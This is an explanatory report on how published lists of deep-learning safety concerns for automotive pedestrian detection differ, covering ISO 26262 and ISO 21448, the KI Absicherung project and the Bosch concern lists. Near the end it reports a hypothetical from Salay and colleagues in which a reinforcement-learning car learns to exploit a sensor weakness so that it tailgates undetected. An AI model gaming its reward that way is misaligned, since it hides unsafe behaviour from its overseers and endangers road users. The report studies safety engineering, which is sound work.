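# Comparing Published Lists of Deep-Learning Safety Concerns for Automated-Driving Perception

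## What a safety concern list is and what it is used for

Automated vehicles perceive their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, a laser sensor that returns a cloud of distance points. A deep neural network (DNN) often identifies the pedestrians, cars and lanes in this data. A DNN is a layered model whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It can miss a pedestrian even when every part of the car works as built. A safety concern list is a catalogue of the underlying reasons for such errors.

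Two of the lists come from engineers at Bosch. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) named nine concerns, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reworked them into fourteen. Typical entries are poor labelling of the training data and changes in the world after training. Other authors and some standards bodies publish concern lists under different names, such as catalogues of "insufficiencies", "AI hazards" or "error causes", and the contents sometimes differ too.

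### A pedestrian detector and how engineers train it

The running example in this report is an imaginary car with one forward-facing camera. A DNN draws a box around every pedestrian in each image, and the car brakes automatically if a boxed pedestrian is on a collision course. The car is designed to drive in city traffic, by day and night, in dry weather and rain, at up to 50 km/h. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD).

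In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a similar system, a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK for a driving simulator, and published the code, the data and the whole safety argument. Its ODD is much less demanding than a city, consisting of a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. SMIRK also uses a radar to determine when to check the camera image.

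Training starts from a dataset of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its annotation, here the boxes around the pedestrians. For each image, the network computes a probability p(y | x) over possible outputs. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, usually the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), which is large when the network gives correct annotations a low probability. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all a small step, and repeats this many times. The procedure is the same for lidar, where xᵢ is a point cloud. The network is not given general facts about people, such as that they have legs, and Willers and colleagues stress that it learns a set of correlations between pixels and boxes.

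To test a network, engineers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters, the validation set to make choices such as thresholds, and the test set, which should play no part in either, to estimate how the network will do on new images. Borg and colleagues used 27,843 validation images to choose 0.448 as the confidence above which SMIRK reports a pedestrian, aiming for no more than one false detection per thousand images. A separate team then tested the network on figures that the developers had kept out of training: a child, a construction worker and a woman in business dress.

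The usual score for a predicted box is intersection over union, the area it shares with the annotated box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. SMIRK's developers counted 0.5 or more as a hit. In one of their images, the prediction scored only 0.3 and therefore counted as a false positive, even though the box contained a real person and braking would have been right if that person had been on a collision course. A score on single images is therefore an indirect guide to whether the car brakes when it should. The team also tested the complete system in 38 driving scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with cones, cubes and other shapes that must not trigger the brakes.

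### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Conventional safety engineering begins with a specification and checks the software against it. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" They argue that human categories are hard to define completely with rules and also need examples. Any rule about upright shapes on two legs can fail on a wheelchair user, a child half hidden by a parked van, or somebody carrying a mattress.

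Perception requirements can be partly specified. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes listing the states to perceive, such as pose and activity, and the features that affect perception, including lighting, occlusion, clothing and crowd density. It adds a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario. SMIRK's requirements are similar. One requires the system to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", which is a demanding requirement but does not describe the appearances it covers. This did little harm in the simulator, where the object catalogue had only eight human figures, but pedestrians in a city are not limited to a fixed set.

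For safety purposes, training data does not seem able to replace the missing specification, although *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) allows that in supervised learning the data could count as detailed requirements. Salay and Czarnecki object that a specification covers every possible input, of which there may be infinitely many, while a training set covers only its own examples, which are not guaranteed to be representative. Their objection fits what practitioners said in the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023). One described clear and precise client requirements that the team found "basically impossible to meet" once it looked at the data. Another said that data classes and accuracy levels had to be worked out by trial and error with the suppliers.

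Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the software verification and testing methods recommended by the automotive standard ISO 26262 remain usable when a component lacks a specification or engineers cannot interpret its model. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half remain usable, even if engineers can understand how the model works. With a specification but a model they cannot interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. A DNN that detects pedestrians has at best a partial specification, and engineers cannot interpret its model. Concern lists fill part of that gap. When engineers cannot check a component against a full description of correct behaviour, they can still review the known ways in which components of its type fail.

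### Malfunctions, insufficient performance and the assurance case

Two standards cover the safety of a car's electronics. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as a failed memory chip or a programming error in the brake controller. It assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it; ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) explicitly excludes the "nominal performance" of the electronics. ISO 21448 covers the rest, called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough. In the running example, ISO 26262 applies if the camera loses power, and ISO 21448 applies if the camera delivers a perfect image but the DNN misses the person in it.

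The boundary between such insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) acknowledges that the insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but treats them separately because the measures against them are different. Neither standard requires zero risk. A risk is "unreasonable" if it is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards, so somebody has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both standards are being revised. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Road vehicles*, gives October 2025 as the start of the revision of ISO 21448, and a new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

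The argument about remaining risk goes into an assurance case, also called a safety case. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application and environment. Salay and Czarnecki explain that under ISO 26262, the safety case traces each hazard to a safety goal, then to increasingly detailed requirements, and finally to test results. This shows that the developers followed the prescribed steps with enough rigour. Rueß and Burton instead want to emphasise evidence that the finished product is safe. Their preference makes sense for a DNN, because a team can follow every step carefully and still not know what the network has learned.

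Assurance cases for machine learning get long. AMLAS, a University of York method for building them, prescribes 34 separate pieces of documentation, and Borg and colleagues needed all 34 for a case covering one simulated pedestrian on an empty road.

### From insufficiency to hazard

ISO 21448 describes how a fault-free system can come to behave dangerously. The process begins with a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or in the performance of a component. This weakness can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in the driving scene, activates it. The component then produces an output insufficiency, a wrong or missing output, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm follows only if someone is also in the way and no one regains control in time. Abrecht and colleagues add an earlier step by defining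 a safety concern as the source of the functional insufficiency.

Their worked example is a road sign. Suppose the car comes to a junction where a sign of a kind unknown to its DNN obliges drivers to stop. The safety concern is that the developers did not train the network on similar signs. The functional insufficiency is the network's failure to generalise to such signs, which has no effect until the car reaches one. The triggering condition is the sign at the junction. The network does not recognise it (output insufficiency), and the car does not detect that it should stop (hazardous behaviour).

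If the network instead mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also orders a stop, the output is still wrong and the concern remains, but the car stops and no hazard follows. Willers and colleagues give a similar case, in which a car at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common performance metrics count that miss the same as one right in front of the car. The number of wrong outputs is therefore a poor measure of danger, and the analysis has to follow the chain through to what the vehicle does.

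In this example, the triggering condition is the new sign, and the concern is that the training data lack it. These seem to be the same fact, but the distinction is useful because developers can change the training data, while the road authority decides on the signs. The functional insufficiency is also hard to classify. ISO's own examples include an uncommon road sign that the system cannot handle because nobody wrote it into the specification, which makes it an insufficiency of specification. If the sign had been specified and the network still failed, it would be a performance insufficiency, even though the camera image and the missed stop would be identical.

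Abrecht and colleagues describe a second version of the missed stop sign, in which the trigger is an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network. The concern here is brittleness, a tendency of outputs to change greatly when the input changes in ways that don't affect the meaning of the scene. Both versions end in the same missed stop but call for different remedies, which is the main reason Abrecht and colleagues give for cataloguing sources instead of wrong outputs. The patch fits ISO 21448 less well because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, and Borg and colleagues left attacks out of SMIRK's safety case for that reason.

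Retroreflective clothing is a documented triggering condition for the pedestrian detector. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three production SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying the street lighting and the clothes. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. Two models hit it in 84% and 88% of their trials, and the third in 2%. When the mannequin wore black with retroreflective strips at the joints, which help human drivers recognise a person, the two weaker cars did not slow down, though both had braked for plain black clothing in at least some conditions. The AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in 2025 tests by the motoring organisation AAA, the systems avoided 60% of night-time impacts, up from none in 2019, but the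 effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

In the chain, the strips are the triggering condition and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. Kidd and Spivey can only guess at the links in between. They suggest that the hardware is insufficient or that the algorithms are "too brittle", but nobody can determine which by testing the car from outside. The manufacturer's engineers can examine the system itself, using a concern list to decide what to look for. They might check, for example, whether the training images contain too few reflective garments or whether the night scenes were carelessly labelled.

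Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", which is an emergency stop for something that is not a person. They rated the miss as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake after a miss but can do nothing about a sudden unwanted stop. That rating depends on an attentive driver, who cannot be relied on in a car that drives itself. SMIRK's architecture also has more safeguards against ghost braking than against misses. A false detection must pass an anomaly detector and a plausibility check before the car brakes, while a single miss by the camera network is enough to prevent braking.

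### What people do with a list

The most direct use of a safety concern list is to outline an assurance case. In KI Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on safe AI for automated driving, the partners used safety concerns to structure their safety argument and develop mitigations, the measures meant to reduce the risk from each concern. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a list derived for driving perception can be reused across projects, while a mitigation usually needs a concrete system and has to change with it.

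A list also helps teams divide the work. Abrecht and colleagues sorted their fourteen concerns by origin so that data, machine-learning, test and safety engineers can see which concerns are theirs and where they depend on each other. In the running example, the people who buy the annotations are responsible for label quality, and the people who know the brakes judge whether a late detection still leaves enough distance to stop.

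When planning tests, engineers use a safety concern to identify where an average may hide a failure. Borg and colleagues reported results for SMIRK's whole verification set and for eight slices of it, including distant pedestrians, running pedestrians, people partly outside the frame, and children. A city detector would need many more slices, and the crosswalk trials suggest that one should cover reflective clothing at night.

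Assessors can also use a published list in an audit, asking developers about each concern in turn. Willers and colleagues hold that releasing such a system requires an argument that its developers have identified, understood and mitigated every safety-related concern. Developers anticipate such questions. Borg and colleagues admit that they required SMIRK's dataset to contain both positive and negative examples partly to pre-empt questions from assessors.

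Anyone building or reviewing a list for the pedestrian detector must first collect the published lists and then align them, since authors use different names for the same problem and the same name for different problems. The next step is to separate output insufficiencies, such as "misses people at night", from their possible causes, such as "too few night images". Entries that would affect any camera system, with or without a DNN, are then removed, such as a dirty lens. Each remaining concern needs a mitigation and a criterion for when the evidence is sufficient. The reviewer then has to judge whether the evidence shows that the mitigation works, and finally look for concerns that none of the lists contains.

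## Starting from the KI Absicherung lists

Engineers with ties to KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") wrote several of the published concern lists. The project ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, Volkswagen led the 24 partners, which included BMW, Opel, Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF. Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, was deputy leader and coordinated the scientific work. The budget was 41 million euros, of which the German economics ministry paid 19.2 million.

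The partners wanted the industry to agree on a method for arguing that an AI function is safe. They planned to take the results to standards committees, including the one for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Their test case was pedestrian detection. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) lists five versions of the detector, ranging from flat boxes around pedestrians to three-dimensional estimates of body pose, and about 80 "mechanisms" for checking such networks or making them safer.

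The partners generated synthetic images for training and testing, which let them specify each scene. The images had limited variety, at least at first. *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the supplier Valeo's final report on its part in the project, records that in 2020 the images did not vary enough in weather and light for a test of unfamiliar conditions, so Valeo's engineers used a different dataset.

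### The nine concerns from Bosch

Bosch, one of the partners in KI Absicherung, wrote the list that the project used to structure its safety argument. Willers and three co-authors, all from Bosch's automated-driving department, finished the paper presenting the list in January 2020, less than seven months into the project. The project funded parts of the research, and two colleagues from the consortium reviewed the paper.

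The broadest of the nine concerns is that the development data may not approximate the real world well (SC-1 in the paper's numbering). The network depends on the distribution of pixel values, which nobody can inspect directly. Engineers instead count things they can name, such as rainy scenes or pedestrians in dark coats, and they can miss factors that change the pixels but have no obvious name. The data can also contain too much or too little of some factor. It can differ further from what a given car records because camera positions and angles vary slightly from car to car.

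Even data that matched the world perfectly at training time would become outdated as new vehicle models appeared on the road. Distributional shift over time (SC-2) therefore calls for measures that keep working throughout the product's life.

Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations (SC-4) is difficult to test. Meeting enough of these situations by chance would take an impractical number of driving hours. Engineers could add them to the test set artificially, but the test score would then no longer be a valid estimate of performance on the road, because that requires the training images, the test images and the images met on the road to be independent samples from the same distribution. A separate test set for rare cases avoids this problem, but engineers then have to know in advance which situations are rare for a network that works on pixel values. They might include a man in a dinosaur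 costume but miss an ordinary man under an unusual mix of street lights, which could also be rare for the network.

Inadequate separation of test and training data (SC-7) makes a network look better than it is. Two video frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures what the network has memorized. Recording the same streets repeatedly has a similar effect. Developers can also spoil a properly separated test set by training until the network meets its target on that set.

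Dependence on labelling quality (SC-8) is a concern in both training and testing, because developers use labels for both. If annotators routinely skip people behind parked cars, the network learns to skip them too, and the test counts the omission as correct.

Two of the three concerns about the network itself are incomprehensible behaviour (SC-3) and brittleness (SC-6). Incomprehensible behaviour means that engineers can hardly trace a prediction back to its causes in the image. This makes it harder to use standard tools such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it. Brittleness includes the effects of noise, weather and rotated objects as well as deliberate attacks. Willers and colleagues are especially worried about adversarial patches, because an attacker can put one in the street without hacking a car.

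The third is unreliable confidence information (SC-5). A detector attaches a confidence c to each box, and the confidences are well calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = c) = c,

so that nine in ten boxes with a confidence of 0.9 really contain a pedestrian. Networks trained with the usual classification loss tend to be overconfident. If they also use rectified linear units, a common component that outputs max(0, z) for an input z, their confidence can become arbitrarily high on data far from the training set. Reliable confidence does not in itself improve detection. Willers and colleagues include it because the rest of the car could use it, for example by giving more weight to another sensor or starting an emergency manoeuvre when the camera network is unsure.

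The last concern is insufficient consideration of safety in metrics (SC-9). For example, a metric may count a distant pedestrian the same as one directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues say this will "inevitably" give a network a worse safety rating than it deserves. That seems too strong, since an average over thousands of easy detections can also make a network look safer than it is by hiding a few misses at close range.

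### Two shorter lists from the same project

Two other papers funded by the project divide the problem differently. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, wrote theirs at Valeo and Volkswagen ("HAD" is highly automated driving). They name five "insufficiencies", which they define as systematic and latent weaknesses of DNNs, and sort them by where an engineer would notice them:

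- Lack of generalisation appears when the input data follow a different distribution from the training data. A network trained on European cities does worse in Asian ones, and a new camera lens can also lower accuracy.
- Lack of robustness is a loss of performance when something disturbs the input, such as dirt or insects on the lens, lost data packets or an adversarial attack.
- Lack of explainability concerns the inner workings. Nobody can rigorously say which features of the image led to a decision.
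- Lack of plausibility concerns the output, such as a pedestrian of impossible size or in a place that physics rules out. Overconfident predictions also belong to this category.
- Lack of efficiency covers computation time and memory. A car has limited hardware, so a demanding network may leave no room for a second one as a backup.

Most of the data concerns in the Bosch list have no separate entry among these five categories. Sämann and colleagues treat such matters as reasons for the insufficiencies. They distinguish "inherited" reasons, which come from the principles of current AI and are accepted as given, from "acquired" reasons, which developers can influence. For instance, an unbalanced dataset is an acquired reason that can make poor generalisation worse. The five categories therefore cover less of the development process than the nine concerns, but they add efficiency and implausible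 output. Sämann and colleagues assert, but do not show, that the categories cover DNN insufficiencies comprehensively.

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, reduced the number of concerns to four: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. Sämann and one of the Bosch engineers behind the nine concerns co-wrote the paper, so the three lists are not independent. Black-box nature corresponds to incomprehensible behaviour, and instability to brittleness. Simple performance issues are a broad category that covers any network that is not accurate enough.

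Incorrect internal logic has no close equivalent in the other two lists. A network can give the right answer for a bad reason and then fail when that reason no longer holds. This seems to fit one of the project's worked examples, in which Nagel describes a safety argument about pedestrians whom a network might misclassify because of pixels outside their bounding boxes. A detector that relies on the crosswalk under a person's feet could score well in tests and miss the same person on bare asphalt. In the Bosch list of nine concerns, this problem would probably fall partly under unsuitable data and partly under incomprehensible behaviour.

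*Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2019) shows how the four-part list developed. It builds a safety argument around representative test cases, robustness, inner representation and logic, and failure detection. Robustness and internal logic carry over almost directly into the 2020 list. The other two became less prominent, perhaps because they describe the evidence and safeguards engineers need, while the later list describes the network's faults.

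### The project's own list

KI Absicherung seems to have worked with a somewhat longer list than Bosch's list of nine. Hüger, who presented the project in 2021 for Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, defined "DNN-specific safety concerns" almost exactly as Willers and colleagues had defined safety concerns. He grouped them under data, DNN characteristics and metrics, and named all three 2020 papers as the basis for the concerns.

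The fullest version is in the slides for a May 2023 talk, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023). Schwalbe, an engineer at the supplier Continental, gives KI Absicherung as the talk's background and lists twelve concerns. Nine match the Bosch list apart from small changes of wording. The other three are insufficient plausibility and lack of algorithmic efficiency, both also found in Sämann and colleagues, and inadequate specification of the ODD. Schwalbe gave the talk almost a year after the project ended, and the slide with the twelve concerns does not credit them to the consortium, so the list could be partly her own. It still fits Hüger's account of a merged list, and the safest description is that the project used the nine Bosch concerns with a few additions.

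According to Valeo's final report, the project partners first held workshops on one mechanism at a time and asked what each could contribute to the safety argument. In 2021 they changed to "evidence workstreams", which grouped several mechanisms under a theme such as one safety concern. Two were titled "Brittleness of DNNs" and "Unreliable Confidence Information", both taken from the Bosch list.

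Valeo supplied the safety engineer, or "safety buddy", for the brittleness workstream. The team tested a baseline network and one trained with AugMix, a method that mixes altered versions of the training images. They compared each network's performance on clean images with its performance on copies altered by brightness changes, random noise and local motion blur. The results went into the robustness branch of the safety argument.

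The partners took most of three years to connect the list of concerns to conventional safety engineering. Safety engineers had derived requirements for the detector from the hazards of the whole car, while machine-learning engineers worked from the list. Nagel reports that how the two fitted together was still an open question in the project's last six months. Valeo's answer started from an unsafe action, such as the car not braking although a pedestrian is dangerously close for its current speed. For each way this could happen, the engineers wrote down the possible causes, including safety concerns, along with the triggering event, the consequences and a requirement for the detector. Meeting the requirement was meant to mitigate the causes as well.

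### From nine concerns to fourteen

Two years after the project ended, Bosch engineers revised the list using feedback from safety and domain experts. Two of the four people who wrote the revision had worked on the original. They also limited its scope more carefully. It covers networks that learn from labelled data, including variants that need fewer human labels, and produce detailed output such as boxes or a class for every pixel. It excludes systems that a manufacturer later fits with new kinds of sensors, and cars used outside the intended conditions.

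The fourteen concerns fall into four categories according to where they mainly come from: the open world, data, the DNN, and its analysis and evaluation.

| Willers and colleagues, 2020 | Abrecht and colleagues, 2024 | Category in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-1: Data distribution is not a good approximation of real world | Highly limited specifiability of operational design domain | Open-world context | Expanded |
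| SC-1 | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Open-world context | Expanded |
| SC-1 | Susceptibility to (data) biases | Data | Expanded |
| SC-1 | Domain mismatch | Data | Expanded |
| SC-2: Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Open-world context | Kept |
| SC-3: Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | DNN characteristics | Kept |
| SC-4: Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Analysis and evaluation | Kept |
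| SC-5: Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | DNN characteristics | Expanded |
| SC-6: Brittleness of DNNs | Brittleness | DNN characteristics | Kept |
| SC-7: Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Data | Kept |
| SC-8: Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Data | Kept |
| SC-9: Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Analysis and evaluation | Expanded |
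| None | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | DNN characteristics | New |
| None | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Analysis and evaluation | New |

Abrecht and colleagues count six concerns as kept, three as expanded into six, and two as new. Of the three expanded concerns, SC-1 became four, and the other two each remain a single entry with a wider meaning. The five additional entries are three from SC-1 and the two new concerns.

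### What the split of SC-1 adds

SC-1 combined several problems that different people have to solve. One is that the ODD can only be partly specified, which affects whoever writes the specification. For a planner, a description of a junction might include the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. A network that processes camera images is also sensitive to illumination, colour and texture, and the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. The specification can therefore only guide data collection, and engineers have to hope that recording in many real situations will also capture details nobody specified. Abrecht and colleagues contrast such recordings with test tracks and synthetic data. KI Absicherung faced the same difficulty with its synthetic images, because a generated street can vary only in ways its makers provide for.

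Insufficient coverage is the gap between a finite dataset and the world it has to represent. The gap is worst in the tails of the distribution. If probability falls off slowly as events become more unusual, rare events can together pose a risk too large to ignore, even when each one is very unlikely.

Susceptibility to biases is the concern that imbalances in the data affect what the network learns. There are fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians, so a random sample of street scenes contains few wheelchair users. Developers can add more images of them, but this may unintentionally change performance on other groups. Abrecht and colleagues also mention fairness, because a detector that systematically misses one group of people discriminates against them.

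Domain mismatch is a difference between the development data and the data in operation that comes from how the data were collected or processed, such as using another camera, another region or synthetic images. A mismatch in the training data may cause the network to learn the wrong features, while a mismatch in the test data gives developers a wrong estimate of its performance on the road. Data from several cameras can also help if developers use them deliberately to add variety in training or to test robustness.

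### What the other changes add

The concern about uncertainty is now wider than calibration. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data, such as a blurred figure, from uncertainty in the model because it has learned too little about a situation. The two need different methods of measurement. If a DNN estimates its own uncertainty, that estimate can fail on unfamiliar inputs in the same way as its other predictions. The usual output function, softmax, has a further limitation. It turns raw scores zₖ into values

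pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

which always add up to one. The network therefore has to divide everything among a fixed set of classes. If its developers defined only cars, cyclists, pedestrians and background, somebody on an electric scooter must come out as one of these, possibly with high confidence.

The revised concern about evaluation corrects the one-sidedness of SC-9 by covering both test sets that are too easy and metrics that penalize harmless errors. A test set full of large, unobstructed pedestrians is a poor measure of performance in a crowded street. The revised concern also includes computation time, because a correct detection that arrives too late can be as harmful as a miss.

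The six concerns that were kept are now described in more detail. Distributional shift now includes ageing sensors and changing fashion. Leakage covers data from the same part of a city, even when the images differ, and labelling quality extends to labels that a sensor or an algorithm produced. Brittleness includes detections that flicker from one video frame to the next, which makes it hard for downstream software to track a person. Abrecht and colleagues also add that some rare cases are easy, while others, such as a mostly hidden pedestrian, may be impossible to learn from a single type of sensor.

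The first new concern, idiosyncrasies of the model building process, covers the developers' own choices of training data, loss and architecture. Willers and colleagues had treated training as a black box. In safety engineering, risk is commonly exposure multiplied by severity, in other words how often something happens and how bad it is. An ordinary loss reflects only exposure, because every training example has the same weight. For a network that labels each pixel, taking a person for road costs as much as taking a bus for a truck. Developers can add a weight wᵢ for severity,

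−Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

or include more of the dangerous examples in the data. Either choice may have side effects. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images, can lower performance on normal images or on some other kinds of disturbance. The concern therefore asks developers to justify such decisions with evidence about possible harm.

The other new entry covers the frequent mismatches between what people want the system to do, what they wrote down, and what the trained network does. Developers of ordinary software have this problem too. Abrecht and colleagues include it because a DNN's developers specify only its data, loss and architecture, and its behaviour emerges from training. Two networks can therefore reach the same score but have different weaknesses. For the pedestrian detector, one network might miss children while the other misses people carrying umbrellas,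 and developers couldn't use the score to choose between them.

### Why the concerns overlap

The revised list keeps some of the project's additions. The problem of specifying the ODD now has its own entry, and the entry on evaluation covers part of efficiency, but implausible output has no entry. Abrecht and colleagues explain that they look for the sources of insufficiencies, while Sämann and colleagues describe properties that DNNs lack. The difference is not always clear, since brittleness stayed on the list but also looks like a missing property.

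The fourteen concerns also overlap. Abrecht and colleagues accept this because a mitigation for the shared part can serve every concern involved. For example, drift detection, which monitors incoming data for changes, helps with both domain mismatch and distributional shift over time. They still list these two separately because developers can choose which camera they record with but cannot control what appears on the road in five years. Combining the entries might hide this difference from the people who have to deal with it.

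The overlap makes the list harder to use for organising work. Suppose the pedestrian detector's training data contain almost no people in reflective clothing at night. An engineer could reasonably record this as insufficient coverage, a data bias, a domain mismatch or a rare case in the long tail. The same new images might address all four, so the duplication does little harm if somebody notices it. The greater danger is that, if a different team handles each concern, every team assumes the problem belongs to another and nobody collects the images.

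## Adding the academic analyses and surveys from 2016 to 2026

The KI Absicherung lists share several authors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they cover the right problems. Other researchers had begun listing the safety problems of machine learning in cars before the project started. Most of the early analyses examined which requirements of an existing standard a trained network could not meet. ISO/PAS 8800 now contains its own gap analysis of ISO 26262, so that part of the work is mainly of historical interest. The problems the researchers found are still useful because some of them have no separate entry in the Bosch lists.

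### Which ISO 26262 methods still apply

ISO 26262 recommends software techniques according to the risk of the function. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 techniques in the part of the standard on software. Of these, 34 apply to single units, the level at which a pedestrian detector would normally sit. They sorted the 34 by how well they suit a trained component:

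- Some work unchanged. Most of these treat the unit as a black box, for example by testing values at the edge of the permitted range. Fault injection also works, since engineers can break links in a network or change its weights at random.
- Some need adapting. In a walk-through, a reviewer follows the code step by step, and nobody can read a neural network that way.
- About 40%, or roughly 14 techniques, do not apply at all. One example is the rule against using a variable name more than once, which has no counterpart in a trained network.

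ISO 26262 highly recommends many of the techniques that work unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so they help least where the risk is highest. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard describe the purpose of each technique. For example, the rule about variable names exists to help reviewers understand the code and notice bugs, so the standard could accept any established way of making a component clearer.

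A year later, Salay and Czarnecki repeated the analysis in more detail. They counted 83 methods, eight more than before. The extra eight may be the coding guidelines, which the earlier count seems to have left out. They also assessed the standard's process requirements one by one.

| Topic in ISO 26262's software part | Verdict for a trained component |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Mostly unusable, though some could make a model easier to interpret |
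| Design principles for code | Unusable |
| Specification of requirements | Partly usable, if developers also specify the data |
| Fault tolerance | Usable |
| Unit testing | Mostly usable, with some methods adapted |
| Structural coverage of tests | Not directly usable, but similar metrics could serve the purpose |
| Similarity of test and operating environments | Usable, and more important than for ordinary code |
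| Verification of the implementation | Mostly usable, but dependent on progress in interpreting models |

A DNN almost always fails some of its unit tests, a serious difficulty that is not apparent from the verdict on unit testing. ISO 26262 requires careful assessment of each failed test at every ASIL, because programmers can correct every error that ordinary software makes on a known input. If the detector were hardware, the standard would tolerate a very low failure rate, because nobody can eliminate random hardware failures.

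*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports that Swedish automotive engineers in workshops asked whether this exception could apply to DNNs, with a misclassification counted as a hardware failure and held to the standard's target values for hardware. They left the question open. One objection is that hardware failures of this kind are random, while a fixed network normally makes the same mistake each time it receives the same image. A failure rate averaged over many journeys would reveal little about the risk at a junction where the car regularly fails to detect people.

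Salay and colleagues also examined an earlier stage, hazard analysis. A driver who overestimates the automation may stop watching the road, and long use may weaken the skills needed to take over. Neither case involves a malfunction, so they recommended widening the definition of "hazard". They also described a car trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. If the car is penalized for driving too close to others, it might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that the short distance goes undetected. They considered this unusual but compatible with the existing rules, because engineers can trace it to a faulty reward.

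Their most restrictive recommendation was to allow machine learning only inside individual components. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. It has no separate lane detector or path planner for an assessor to examine, and any internal structure that resembles one may change when developers retrain the network.

### Writing requirements for a trained component

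Salay and Czarnecki proposed twelve new process requirements and amended three existing ones. The first new requirement is a decision gate, which forbids machine learning wherever an ordinary program would do. For example, developers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with lidar or radar, but they cannot do this for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". If the car only has to avoid pedestrians, the obstacle requirement is enough, since it covers them too. The car needs to distinguish people from other obstacles only for harder decisions, such as which of two obstacles to hit when it cannot avoid both.

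Where developers do use machine learning, Salay and Czarnecki require them to write the strongest partial specification they can. It can contain sufficient conditions, which identify definite pedestrians, and necessary conditions, which rule out objects that fail them. An upright figure with a head, torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, although many pedestrians do not fit this description. Anything taller than 8 feet is almost certainly not a pedestrian. The 2017 paper set the limit at 9 feet, so even this simple rule depends on judgement.

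A second kind of partial specification is an invariant, a change to the image that should not change the answer. If F is the detector's classification and g is a change such as adding snow, then

F(g(x)) = F(x)

for every image x. Developers can use invariants to make additional training images from existing ones and to check the finished network. Brittleness is largely a failure to satisfy equations like this one. Invariants also avoid a problem with the description of an upright figure, which defines a pedestrian by arms and legs although nobody can fully specify an arm or a leg in pixels either.

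Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, based the detector's requirements on the vehicle's needs. Their template requires the detector to locate people from a distance X₁ with a lateral accuracy X₂, a false-negative rate X₃ and a false-positive rate X₄. The values can vary with the car's speed or the time left before a collision. Such a requirement is easier to test than a definition of a pedestrian, but it relies on assumptions that engineers must justify separately. One is that the chosen type of network could meet the requirement given suitable data and settings, which the team may not know for a new detector.

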